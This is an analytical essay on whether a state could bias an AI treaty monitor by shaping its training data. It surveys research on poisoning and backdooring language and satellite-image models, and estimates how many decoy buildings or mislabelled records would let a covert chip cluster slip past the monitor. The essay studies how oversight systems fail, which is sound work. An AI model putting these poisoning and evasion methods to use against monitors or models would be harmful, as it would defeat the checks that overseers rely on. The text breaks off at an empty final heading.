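# Could a state bias an AI treaty monitor by shaping its training data over many years?

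## What would a treaty monitor learn from, and how much of it does the inspected state control?

A treaty monitor is a machine-learning system that searches images and records for signs that a state is breaking an agreement. For an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), many of those signs would be buildings. Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, and the chips need halls, power and cooling, much of which a satellite can photograph. The monitor learns to distinguish a data centre from a warehouse by studying examples, not by following written rules. Some of those examples come from the country under inspection, whose government strongly influences what people build there and what goes into the public records about it.

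Suppose the inspected state wants to run a covert cluster, a large group of AI chips that breaches the agreement, in a hall that its land registry lists as a warehouse. The hall will need a substation, rows of backup generators and a lot of cooling equipment, and a monitor that has learned to associate those things with data centres will probably flag it. The state could try to hide the equipment, or it could start several years earlier by fitting real warehouses around the country with heavy refrigeration, generators and oversized grid connections. Each time the monitor's operators retrain it on new images, the training data would include more of these warehouses, all correctly recorded as warehouses. By the time the state builds the covert cluster, the monitor may classify the hall as another warehouse.

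Data poisoning is altering or adding training data so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. In laboratory experiments, quite small amounts of altered data have been enough. An experimenter can edit a folder of images directly, while a government would influence the data through the physical structures it builds. How much their positions differ depends first on what the monitor learns from.

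### What an agreement would limit

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists rules that states might want to check. States might have to test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, stop developing a model whose risks nobody can manage, disclose how much computing went into training, or restrict models specialised for military use. These rules concern models, data and code, but checking them means accounting for chips, because the activities they cover take thousands of high-end chips running for months. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, says that of the possible limits, those on training compute are the most straightforward to verify because data centres and their power sources are visible.

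Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks: whether the computing a state declared happened as described, whether it obeyed the rules, whether any declared cluster also did undeclared work, and whether the state has clusters it never declared. For the first three, the verifier already knows where the clusters are. For the last, it must search a whole country for a building that its owner is trying to hide.

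A cheat who behaves rationally will go wherever detection is least likely, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly that of the weakest check. If the checks on declared sites would each catch a violation nine times in ten and the search for undeclared sites would catch one three times in ten, the regime as a whole stands at about three in ten. (Baker and colleagues add that this ignores small violations spread over several checks, and cases where one route costs the cheat much more than another.)

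Satellites would be only one part of the search. Baker and colleagues rely mainly on security features in the chips, devices attached to the chips, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement, along with inspections for undeclared clusters, information from suppliers and financial audits. On that view, a state that biased the monitor would have disabled one of the weaker safeguards and would still have to get past the others.

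Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, give remote sensing more prominence, listing it first among the methods a country can use without the suspect's permission. They suggest that commercial satellites with sub-metre resolution could identify cooling units, and that infrared images could reveal heat from a data hall whose owner has hidden it from ordinary cameras. Machine-learning methods from nuclear non-proliferation work could then sort the images. They also note that a state could try to avoid detection by building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water.

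### The nearest thing to a working monitor

No monitor for an AI treaty appears to be in operation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, calls automated detection of data centres "primarily conceptual at present". It would require a great many training images, and data centres are hard to distinguish systematically from other industrial sites. The use of AI is further along in nuclear verification. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, increasingly uses AI to analyse data from its surveillance system.

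The closest detailed proposal also comes from the nuclear field. In *Inspections without Inspectors*, a joint report from Princeton University and the Federation of American Scientists, Morić and Korda (2025) looked for a successor to New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic weapons until February 2026. Russia would not accept regular on-site inspections, so they asked how much of the monitoring satellites could do if both sides cooperated. Each side would keep declaring its weapons, would not interfere with the other's satellites, and would put things in view for them to photograph, for instance by opening a missile silo at a time the other side had chosen.

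The system would use machine learning at both air bases and weapon stores. At air bases, radar satellites would take pictures in any weather, and an algorithm would detect, classify and count the bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to read codes painted on the aircraft. At weapon stores, software would compare radar images from successive passes to find disturbed ground or vehicle tracks, and alert analysts to anything unusual. The report illustrates automated aircraft detection with radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base.

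Not all of this applies to AI chips. Data centres vary by company, climate and country, whereas a bomber has a fixed shape and silo designs have changed little in seventy years. But AI monitors would still depend on accumulated experience. Morić and Korda expect remote monitoring to improve as observers learn a base's operational patterns. They consider a state that disguises missile loading as maintenance, and argue that an abnormal rate of maintenance would reveal the deception. This assumes that the observers learned the normal rate when the state was not already inflating it.

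### Three ways to build the monitor

A machine-learning system has two stages, training and use. During training, the operators feed it past data and it adjusts its internal numbers. During use, those numbers stay fixed while the system judges a site it has not encountered before.

A classifier learns from examples that come with answers. Write $x$ for a satellite image and $y$ for its label, the answer attached to it: 1 for "data centre", 0 for "warehouse". The model computes a score $f_\theta(x)$ between 0 and 1, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers, and training searches for the $\theta$ that makes the average error over $N$ examples small:

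$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the score lies from the label. Once trained, the monitor flags any site whose score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold gives higher recall (the fraction of real violations that the monitor flags) but more false alarms (lawful sites that it flags). A state can influence the training images $x_i$ through what it builds, the labels $y_i$ through what it records, and later the image $x$ of the covert site.

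An anomaly detector doesn't need labeled examples. It uses images and records of a territory from some past period to build a statistical picture of what is normal there (the baseline), then flags whatever lies far from it. This is useful for treaty work because there are almost no known covert clusters for a classifier to learn from. But the detector treats anything present in the training period as normal, including a cluster that nobody had noticed. The baseline for a country also has to come from that country, while a classifier could train on buildings from all over the world.

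Wasil and colleagues propose watching electricity use, customs data and financial transactions, and much of that evidence would reach the verifier as documents. These call for a different tool, a language model, which is the kind of system behind chatbots. It could read building permits, import filings, company accounts and local news in bulk and pick out inconsistencies, such as a modest warehouse with a grid connection large enough for a small town. Such a model has usually been trained on an enormous body of general text before it is given any of these records. A forged permit supplied while the model is in use doesn't change what it learned in training. But if the permits in its training text repeatedly show warehouses in one country with connections of that size, the model learns to treat them as normal and no longer picks them out.

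Most of the evasion that Wasil and colleagues describe happens while the monitor is in use. A state that buries its data centre hides it without altering the monitor, and the concealment has to hold on every satellite pass, against human analysts as well as software. If the state poisons the training data instead, the image is accurate but the model misjudges it. An analyst who looked at the same image might well see the problem. But monitors are needed because there are far too many images for analysts to check, so an analyst may never see a site that the model gives a low score.

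### Who supplies the data

An inspected state can affect the evidence in four ways. It can change the scene in front of the sensor, change a record, change the label that someone derives from a record, or grant or refuse access.

| Source | Who produces it | What the inspected state can change |
|---|---|---|
| Optical satellite images | Foreign governments; firms such as Airbus and Planet Labs | Scene: roofs, cooling plant, generators, loading docks |
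| Thermal images | Foreign governments; firms such as SatVu | Scene: how much heat leaves a site, and where |
| Radar images | Foreign governments; firms such as ICEYE and Capella Space | Scene: metal structures, traffic, disturbed ground |
| Electricity data | The state's own utilities; foreign intelligence services in part | Record: reported loads. Scene: real consumption, or a power plant on the site. Access: foreign meters |
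| Permits | The state's national and local authorities | Record, and any label that comes from it |
| Customs and company records | The state's customs service and registries; trading partners hold their own copies | Record: its own copies, and the use of shell companies |
| Declarations of clusters | The state itself | Record and label |
| Inspection results | Foreign or international inspectors | Access: which sites, when, at what notice. Scene: whatever it can move beforehand |

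The inspected state rarely controls a foreign satellite, but it always has influence over what the satellite photographs on its territory. The local share, the fraction of the training data about a territory that the inspected state can influence, is therefore close to 100% for satellite images, even though the state never alters the images themselves. The share is smaller for customs data, because the exporting country also keeps records.

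How much a state gains by rearranging the scene depends on how visible the real differences between data centres and other buildings are. The Federation of American Scientists lists the features that mark a large data centre from above: a big pale flat roof, generators in neat rows, cooling towers with wide circular fans, and a substation. A building of the same size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. All of these rules have exceptions. In hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors. Chillers that use water usually are, and some sites take their power from a plant miles away. A state that wanted to remove these features from a covert cluster could therefore copy lawful designs, and one that wanted to add them to warehouses could buy the equipment. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that anyone can reliably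 find even the largest data centres in optical images without knowing beforehand where to look. A monitor working this close to the limit of what a trained analyst can do could tolerate little loss of accuracy.

Some features cost much more to imitate than others. A few dozen dummy fan units on a roof are cheap, but heat is expensive to fake. The Federation of American Scientists studied sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Ten decoy warehouses that each gave off 50 megawatts would use 500 megawatts, well above the 300 megawatts that the Federation cites as the expected capacity of Colossus, xAI's very large AI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. A state could avoid this waste by hiding clusters among industries that already produce a lot of heat, and Wasil and colleagues mention power plants as a disguise. Thermal images still look like the hardest of the three kinds to poison, but they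 are also the least proven for this purpose. The Federation leaves them to future research and points to a commercial satellite, launched in March 2026, that resolves 3.5 metres in the thermal band.

### Ajman and Memphis

Records are easier to distort than buildings, and they go wrong even when no government is trying to deceive anyone. The Federation of American Scientists compared records with images at two sites. At one, in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data centre, and a free satellite image from the day before supports this. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground to the east. The Federation judged that the steel was only nearing completion around August, though it acknowledges that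 Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. The timetable also slipped, from operation by the third quarter of 2025 in the first announcement to December 2026 for an initial phase in the April statement.

xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus in Memphis, but by April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35. The photographs came from a flight commissioned for the purpose, although the Federation of American Scientists thinks a purchased satellite image could have shown the same thing. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12, at a time when the company had approval for 15 permanent ones.

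Both cases suggest that images are a good check on documents, but that a monitor trained on those documents would be less reliable. A training set that dated the stages of construction by company announcements would have labelled a photograph of half-laid foundations "steel complete", and a language model given only the permits would have counted fewer than half the turbines in Memphis. It also helped that people already knew where both sites were and had reasons to look, and that a private aeroplane could fly over one of them. A government that wanted its permits to go unchallenged could forbid such flights, but it could not forbid satellites from photographing the site.

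### Where the labels come from

People who label training images of data centres rely on local sources more than one might expect. No complete public list of data centres exists. Some companies publish their own locations, and independent directories compile the rest from permits and news reports, with uneven results. Even the Memphis study relied on an annotated image published by the local utility to confirm that two of the structures were substations. In many countries, the government owns the utility. Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* that for years analysts outside China followed its nuclear forces partly through "breadcrumbs" in state media. In 2021, open-source researchers discovered 320 new missile silos in China.

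A treaty would add another source of labels. States would declare their large clusters, as Baker and colleagues assume, and a monitor would naturally learn what a "data centre" looks like from those declared sites. The inspected state would then have some control over what the examples look like. It could put its declared chips in conspicuous campuses with outdoor cooling towers and house the rest in plainer buildings. Worse, if the monitor's operators treated every undeclared building as an example of something harmless, an existing covert cluster would enter the training set labelled "warehouse", and training would push the monitor towards that label.

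Inspectors could supply better labels because they can see inside a building, but they could supply only a few. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and training a classifier normally takes thousands of examples. The inspected state also has some control over the terms of a visit. Under New START it had an hour between the announcement of an inspection and the lockdown of the base, and Morić and Korda report that this was often long enough for Russia to move its mobile launchers out. A state could not remove thousands of chips with their power and cooling equipment in an hour, so to hide a covert cluster it would have to delay the visit or refuse it. Refusing would itself be suspicious. Morić and Korda observe that inspections rarely turn up outright violations, and that a party's unwillingness to cooperate or explain itself is a better sign that something is wrong.

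## What do experiments on poisoning a small part of the training data show?

In most experiments on data poisoning, researchers poison a small part of a training set, train a model on it, and count how often the model makes the error they wanted. They also check that the model still does its ordinary work, since operators would soon replace a monitor that failed at everything. A state considering building misleading warehouses over several years would want to know how many it needed, and the experimental results differ widely for different kinds of error.

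The amount of poison an attack needs matters only if an outsider can get any into a real training set. For years, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker could. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

### Pictures that change after collection

Many of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, without the images themselves, because storing and redistributing the pictures would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems. Anyone who trains a model on such a list must download the pictures from whoever owns the addresses at that point, sometimes years after the list was made. If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses, and the list will still pair them with the original captions.

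At July 2023 prices, spending $60 a year on lapsed domain names would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in a collection. That is about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million captioned images listed in LAION-400M. Carlini and colleagues bought some lapsed names, answered every request with an error message, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. Older collections were more exposed, with about 6.5% of the images in a 2010 collection of faces hosted on lapsed domains, compared with 0.3% in a 2022 list of 2.3 billion images.

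They also searched two collections for signs that somebody had already tried this, and found none. They did find that about 175 million of LAION-400M's images differed measurably from the originals some five months after its release, but a sample of the affected sites turned up nothing malicious. A few thousand deliberate changes would be hard to spot among so many innocent ones.

An attacker could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Its editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train language models on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia takes on a published schedule. A false edit that is live during a snapshot stays in the training data even after editors correct the page.

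Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of their attempts, the model misclassified one particular image in the way they had chosen beforehand. In a separate test, they made a filter for indecent images reject a harmless picture more than 90% of the time.

A government designing its own covert cluster also knows in advance roughly what the monitor's images will show, but not the exact images. A satellite photographs the same roof at different angles, in different seasons and under different light, so an error tied to one picture would be of little use.

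### A fixed number or a fixed percentage

How much influence an attacker gains from controlling 0.01% of a training set depends on how the number of poisoned examples an attack needs, $k$, changes with the total number of examples, $N$. If an attack needs a fixed percentage $p$ of the training set, then $k = pN$, and operators can protect a monitor by adding clean data from sources the attacker can't reach. If it needs a fixed number of examples, $k$ stays the same as $N$ grows, and adding clean data doesn't help.

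Earlier experiments on language models had assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents. The group, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute among others, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data, and ran every case three times.

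The poisoned documents taught the models a backdoor, a learned fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here the trigger was a short string of text, and the models wrote gibberish after it. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest models, which trained on 260 billion tokens, the poisoned share was

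$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens of text used to train a 600-million-parameter model. If poisoning required a fixed percentage of the training data, the largest models would have needed about 5,400 documents to match that share. At the 0.1% that earlier work assumed, they would have needed about 155,000.

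In a set of experiments that required less compute, Souly and colleagues deliberately varied the percentage of poisoned examples. They took Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its training from the halfway point with between 0.1% and 5% of the examples poisoned. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, largely regardless of how much clean text came between them. Strings that merely resembled the trigger rarely caused the switch, so anyone testing such a model without knowing the trigger would probably find nothing wrong.

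The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training that fits a general model to a particular job. The attack was meant to make a model that normally refuses harmful requests comply with them when the trigger was present. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo gave a similar result. These results may matter more for treaty work than the experiments on training from scratch, because a verification body would probably fine-tune an existing model on a modest set of labelled sites.

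Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. Its success rate had reached almost 100%, but it fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of training on clean text only. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. Because they compared only three mixtures, they drew no conclusion about which kind produces the longest-lasting backdoor. In one case, the backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger by the end. These results are somewhat reassuring for operators who retrain a monitor regularly, provided that the new data are clean.

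Souly and colleagues point to Carlini's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which is far more than 250 documents. But writing gibberish on cue is one of the simplest faults a model can learn, and the researchers leave open whether more complicated behaviour takes more examples. They did not test whether backdoors planted in early training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable product. They also did not test models above 13 billion parameters, so the assumption that larger models would need the same number of documents is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

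### Bias without a trigger

A state could bias a monitor without any trigger. It might want the monitor to rate heavily cooled buildings as harmless in general, so that the covert cluster needs no special mark. The closest experiment on this kind of bias comes from medicine. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced small parts of The Pile, a popular collection of training text, with articles that contained false medical claims. They generated the articles with a commercial language model for less than $100 per 50,000.

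Alber and colleagues report in their supplement that they trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on about 31 billion tokens and models with 4 billion parameters on about 105 billion. They then prompted the models with plain phrases, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment" or "risks", and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages. None of these prompts contained a trigger, so the poisoned models made their errors in response to text that any user might type.

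The first models had 0.5% or 1% of their training text poisoned, which is a large share. The team then used false claims about vaccines to look for the smallest dose that still had an effect. According to a press account, Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, more than 10% of answers contained wrong information when 0.01% of the text was poisoned, and more than 7% were harmful at 0.001%. Clean models make medical errors too, so the increase over a clean model is a better measure of the poisoning's effect than the total error rate. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper's figure for the smallest dose, a 4.8% increase in harmful content from about 2,000 articles, or one million tokens in 100 billion. The effect is real but modest, and much weaker than the near-certain response to a trigger in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

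The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, including 1,273 questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, so ordinary tests did not reveal the damage. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) reports a similar result for OpenAI's GPT-4o after fine-tuning on poisoned medical data. Alber and colleagues caught 91.9% of the harmful content by comparing the models' output with a database of some 416,000 accepted medical relationships. Treaty inspectors have no comparable reference work on covert clusters.

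In their supplement, Alber and colleagues sorted the parts of The Pile by how easily an outsider could insert falsehoods, and they counted government vetting as a protection, as with documents from the European Parliament. This makes sense for medicine, where the likely attacker is a stranger on the internet. But when a treaty monitor reads building permits and customs filings, the government that vets them is the party with a motive to deceive.

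In the medical study, Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles. They scaled up the 2,000 articles in proportion to the training text, which assumes that the percentage of poisoned text matters rather than the number of articles. If the finding of Souly and colleagues carried over, 2,000 would still be enough. Neither group tested which of these is right for a bias without a trigger.

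The percentage may well matter more here. The trigger string occurs nowhere in the clean text, so nothing there contradicts what the poisoned documents teach about it, whereas false claims about vaccines have to compete with all the true ones. According to the press account, the 60 medical topics in the study averaged well over 200,000 mentions each, so a small effect from 2,000 articles is unsurprising.

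An idealised classifier shows what this competition would mean for a treaty monitor. Suppose that the training set contains $m$ buildings with the usual outward features of a data centre, all labelled "data centre". The inspected state then adds $k$ buildings that look the same from above, all correctly labelled "warehouse". If nothing else in the images distinguishes the two groups, a well-trained model will give such a building a score of about $m/(m+k)$. If the monitor's threshold is $t$, the state succeeds only if

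$$\frac{m}{m+k} < t, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad k > m\,\frac{1-t}{t}.$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the state needs more warehouses than there are matching data centres. With a cautious threshold of 0.1, it needs more than nine times as many. Every data centre that the operators add from elsewhere in the world raises $m$, so the state has to add more warehouses. But if the model can tell which country a site is in, only the data centres in that country count towards $m$, and there may be very few. If a trigger appears on no data centre in the training set, $m$ is zero. The state then needs only enough examples for the model to learn the trigger, which for the language models was between 100 and 250.

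### Experiments on satellite images

A treaty monitor would learn from satellite images as well as text, but there is much less research on poisoned satellite images. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, a 2022 review by Xu, Bai and colleagues, described this research as still in its infancy.

Brewer, Lin and Runfola (2022) appear to have run the first backdoor experiments on satellite images, in *Susceptibility & defense of satellite image-trained convolutional networks to backdoor attacks*. As a trigger, they pasted a white square, 25 pixels wide, into the image. The attack's effectiveness ranged from 0 to 100%, depending heavily on which two categories they tried to make the model confuse. Two existing defences, which look for unusual activity inside the model, were mostly ineffective. For a treaty, the pair that matters is "data centre" and "warehouse", and with so wide a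 range we can't predict how well the attack would work on it.

Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, wanted a trigger that people would not notice. They blended a faint pattern into the whole image, using only the pattern's broad variations in brightness and colour and not its fine detail. They tested it on four sets of aerial and satellite images. In two of them, UC Merced (2,100 images in 21 categories) and AID (10,000 images in 30 categories), the model had to assign each image to a category such as "harbour" or "parking lot". In the other two, which covered the German town of Vaihingen and the city of Zurich, the model had to identify what every pixel showed.

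Dräger and colleagues poisoned 30% of the training images, far more than the less than 0.001% used in the experiments on text, and gave each poisoned image a wrong label. With ResNet18, a common image classifier, the stronger version of their pattern caused errors on 89% of the triggered images in UC Merced and 98% in AID. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 96% to 94% in UC Merced and from 95% to 94% in AID. When they tested the white-square method of Brewer and colleagues on the same classifier, it caused errors on 94% of the triggered images in AID but only 45% in UC Merced. Accuracy on clean images in UC Merced also fell to 84%, a drop that an operator might well notice.

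On the pixel-by-pixel task, the subtler version of the pattern led to errors on 85 to 90% of pixels, while the white square led to errors on 9 to 42%. The low end of the white square's range may not reflect the attack at all, because Dräger and colleagues counted every wrong answer on a triggered image as a success, including errors that a clean model would have made anyway. An inspected state would need a more specific error, because it gains nothing if the monitor mistakes its covert cluster for a power station and still sends an analyst to look.

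A comparison of the experiments by count gives a different impression from a comparison by percentage.

| Training data | Poisoned examples | Share of the training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioned web images | 1,000 images | 0.00025% | Chosen image misclassified in 60% of attempts |
| Text, 13-billion-parameter model | 250 documents | 0.00016% | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Text with false vaccine claims | About 2,000 articles | 0.001% | 4.8% more harmful content, without a trigger |
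| UC Merced | 315 images | 30% | Errors on 89% of triggered images |
| AID | 1,500 images | 30% | Errors on 98% of triggered images |

The percentages of poisoned examples differ by a factor of almost 200,000, but the counts differ by a factor of only eight. The satellite experiments can't support the conclusion that a few hundred to a few thousand poisoned examples are enough for almost any model, because Dräger and colleagues never diluted their poisoned images with a much larger clean set. The size of the training set was fixed within each collection, so the number and percentage of poisoned images rose together. The white square worked better on AID, where 30% meant 1,500 images instead of 315, as expected if the number matters. But the two collections also differ in their categories and image sharpness.

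Poisoning more of the training set also reduced accuracy on clean images. With a very faint version of the pattern on UC Merced, that accuracy was about 92% when Dräger and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the training set and about 63% when they poisoned four tenths. A monitor with only 63% accuracy would not stay in service for long.

They did not try clean-label poisoning, in which every example has its correct label and looks ordinary to a human checker. The refrigerated warehouses would be clean-label poisoning. To use a trigger, a government would also have to get it into a foreign satellite's images. At the resolution of the UC Merced images, a square 25 pixels wide would be 7.5 metres wide on the ground. Someone could paint that on a roof, but nobody could build a faint pattern that covers the whole scene.

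None of these experiments tested a treaty monitor. The categories in UC Merced include storage tanks and mobile home parks but not data centres, and AID puts all industrial sites into one category. The model closest to a monitor is in *Deep Learning from Space* (Brewer, 2022), the doctoral dissertation that includes the white-square experiments. In one chapter, Brewer trained a model to find individual industrial sites in China on satellite images and track their growth, which is much of what a treaty monitor would have to do. But he used UC Merced and a set of road images for the poisoning chapter.

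## Do those results apply to a state that controls only its own territory?

The poisoning experiments let the attacker choose any example and give it any label, but most limited the attacker to a tiny fraction of the training set. A government that wants to bias a treaty monitor has much less control over each example, but it influences nearly all of the examples that show its own country.

### What a government can put into the data

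A government has to build something to change what a foreign satellite records. Each misleading warehouse costs money, takes months or years to finish and needs a plausible owner, and the state can't test a hundred designs to see which works best.

In return, the image is authentic, so examining the file will not reveal tampering, and satellites photograph the building repeatedly. If the operators kept one image of each site per week, five warehouses would supply 260 images a year, about as many as the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. This comparison overstates the state's influence, because fifty pictures of one roof probably affect a model much less than pictures of fifty roofs. Operators could also keep only one image per site.

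A treaty might forbid some of this. Under SALT II, the 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear launchers, both sides refrained from concealment that would impede verification, as Morić and Korda describe. A similar rule would cover camouflage netting over a covert cluster, but it would be harder to apply to a warehouse in full view with more cooling equipment than it needs.

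Records are much easier to distort. If the monitor is a language model that reads them, the government has nearly as much freedom as the laboratory attacker, as long as the records don't contradict what satellites and trading partners can see.

### Who decides what a building is called

Control of labels alone can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They first trained a model on conventionally poisoned data, in which some pictures contained a trigger, and recorded how its internal numbers changed. They then searched for labels that would cause similar changes in a model trained on the clean pictures, and changed the 1,000 labels that ranked highest in the search, 2% of the total.

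The trigger then produced the chosen error 99.4% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 1.8 percentage points. However, Jha and colleagues picked those 1,000 labels from the whole collection. A state that supplied 2% of a monitor's training data could change the labels only on its own images, which might not include the most useful ones. The state may not need a trigger, though, because Jha and colleagues point out that an attacker can easily cause errors on ordinary images by corrupting labels.

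The state has this power only if the monitor's builders take labels from its records or declarations. If foreign analysts label the images without using those sources, the state must rely on clean-label poisoning with real buildings.

### Two per cent of the world and all of the country

Suppose a monitor learns from 1,000,000 labelled tiles, small squares cut from satellite images. Of these, 20,000 show the inspected state, and 200 of those show its large buildings with high electricity use. Real collections can be this large. The Functional Map of the World, a public set of images labelled by land or building use, has over a million images from more than 200 countries, according to *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024).

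If the state gets all 200 labelled as warehouses or factories, it has changed every local example that matters to the treaty but only 0.02% of the training set. Even if the monitor then misjudged every building of this kind in the country, its accuracy on a test set with the same mix of tiles would fall by about 0.02 percentage points, which nobody would notice.

The damage depends on how much the model relies on local examples. Let the training set also contain 5,000 tiles of similar buildings elsewhere, all of them data centres with the correct label. A model that ignored location would give such a building a score of about 5,000/5,200, or 0.96, and flag it. A model that judged each country only by its own examples would give it a score of zero. Real models fall somewhere in between, which we can represent crudely with a weight $w$ on the local examples:

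$$\text{score} \approx (1-w)\times 0.96 + w \times 0$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the covert cluster escapes once $w$ exceeds about 0.48. With a threshold of 0.1, $w$ has to exceed about 0.9.

No state could mislabel all 200 buildings, because other governments would already know about some of its data centres. If 40 of the 200 are declared data centres with correct labels, the local score rises from zero to 0.2. A monitor with a threshold of 0.1 would flag the covert cluster no matter how much it relied on local examples. It would also flag the other 160 buildings, which look the same. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, and at that rate visiting them all would take almost nine years.

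### Attacks on one group

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues tested this kind of attack directly in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020). In subpopulation poisoning, the attacker tries to make a model err on one group of similar examples without changing its performance on anything else. The attacker doesn't need to add a trigger to the examples in that group.

Their simplest method was to add mislabeled examples that resembled the target group to the training set. They measured the number of these examples against the size of the group, not the whole set. To find groups, they either used descriptions attached to the data, such as age and race, or had a program sort the examples into 100 clusters based on how similarly a model represented them. In one test, 126 mislabeled examples, equal to about 0.5% of a training set of 25,000 photographs, raised the error rate on one cluster by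 74 percentage points.

The table gives the average rise in error, in percentage points, for the five worst-hit clusters in each of three collections. These results come from large models already trained on other data, as a treaty monitor probably would be.

| Training data | One false example per two genuine | One per genuine | Two per genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 29 | 62 | 63 |
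| Photographs of faces | 24 | 39 | 43 |
| Film reviews | 4 | 13 | 30 |

When the attacker added one false example for each genuine example in the target group, average accuracy outside the group fell by 1.3 points for CIFAR-10, 2.9 for faces and 0.5 for film reviews. On these data at least, the attacker had to match the number of genuine examples in the group, however large the rest of the training set was. The text model was harder to mislead than the image models, which is mildly encouraging for a monitor that reads permits.

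An inspected state shouldn't expect results quite this good. The table shows the five worst-hit clusters out of 100, and many others resisted the attack. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested stronger attacks on census data and found a similarly wide spread in vulnerability. A state can't swap its territory for a more vulnerable one, so its position is closer to the tests in which Jagielski and colleagues defined groups in advance by race and age. Those tests used a smaller model and two false examples per genuine one, and error in the five worst-hit groups rose by 19 points on average. Within its borders, the state can still put the covert cluster in whichever kind of building the monitor seems to judge least reliably.

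The face experiment also suggests that removing the coordinates from a monitor's images wouldn't necessarily stop the monitor from treating one country separately. The model in that experiment was learning to classify gender and was given no information about race or age beyond the pixels, yet attacks on groups defined by race and age still worked. Jagielski and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to recognise those characteristics by itself. Likewise, a monitor might learn to recognise a country from its roofs, roads and soil.

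In one respect, the state would be in a stronger position than the experimenters, who could only add false examples to a training set that still contained the genuine ones. A state that supplies the labels can also mislabel the genuine examples. This matters for TRIM, a defence that repeatedly trains a model and discards the examples that fit it worst. In a small artificial demonstration, Jagielski and colleagues added 30 false examples to a group of 20 genuine ones. The model learned the false label, so TRIM discarded the genuine examples, which made the attack more effective. On real data, TRIM almost eliminated the damage in some groups and did nothing for others.

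They also proved that some learners can't avoid the problem. If a learner makes a separate decision for each group, and the smallest group makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of $n$ examples, then fewer than $2\alpha n$ false examples are almost certain to be enough to mislead it about that group. If the 200 buildings were the smallest group in the million-tile example, the number would be

$$2 \times 0.0002 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 400.$$

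Real neural networks only partly fit this description. Even with two false examples per genuine one, the attacks never reduced accuracy on any group to zero. The proof also doesn't account for human help. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a varied, carefully labelled test set could reveal an attack if the test set's designers knew which groups to include. The builders of a treaty monitor would at least know which countries to include.

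### How much the state knows about the monitor

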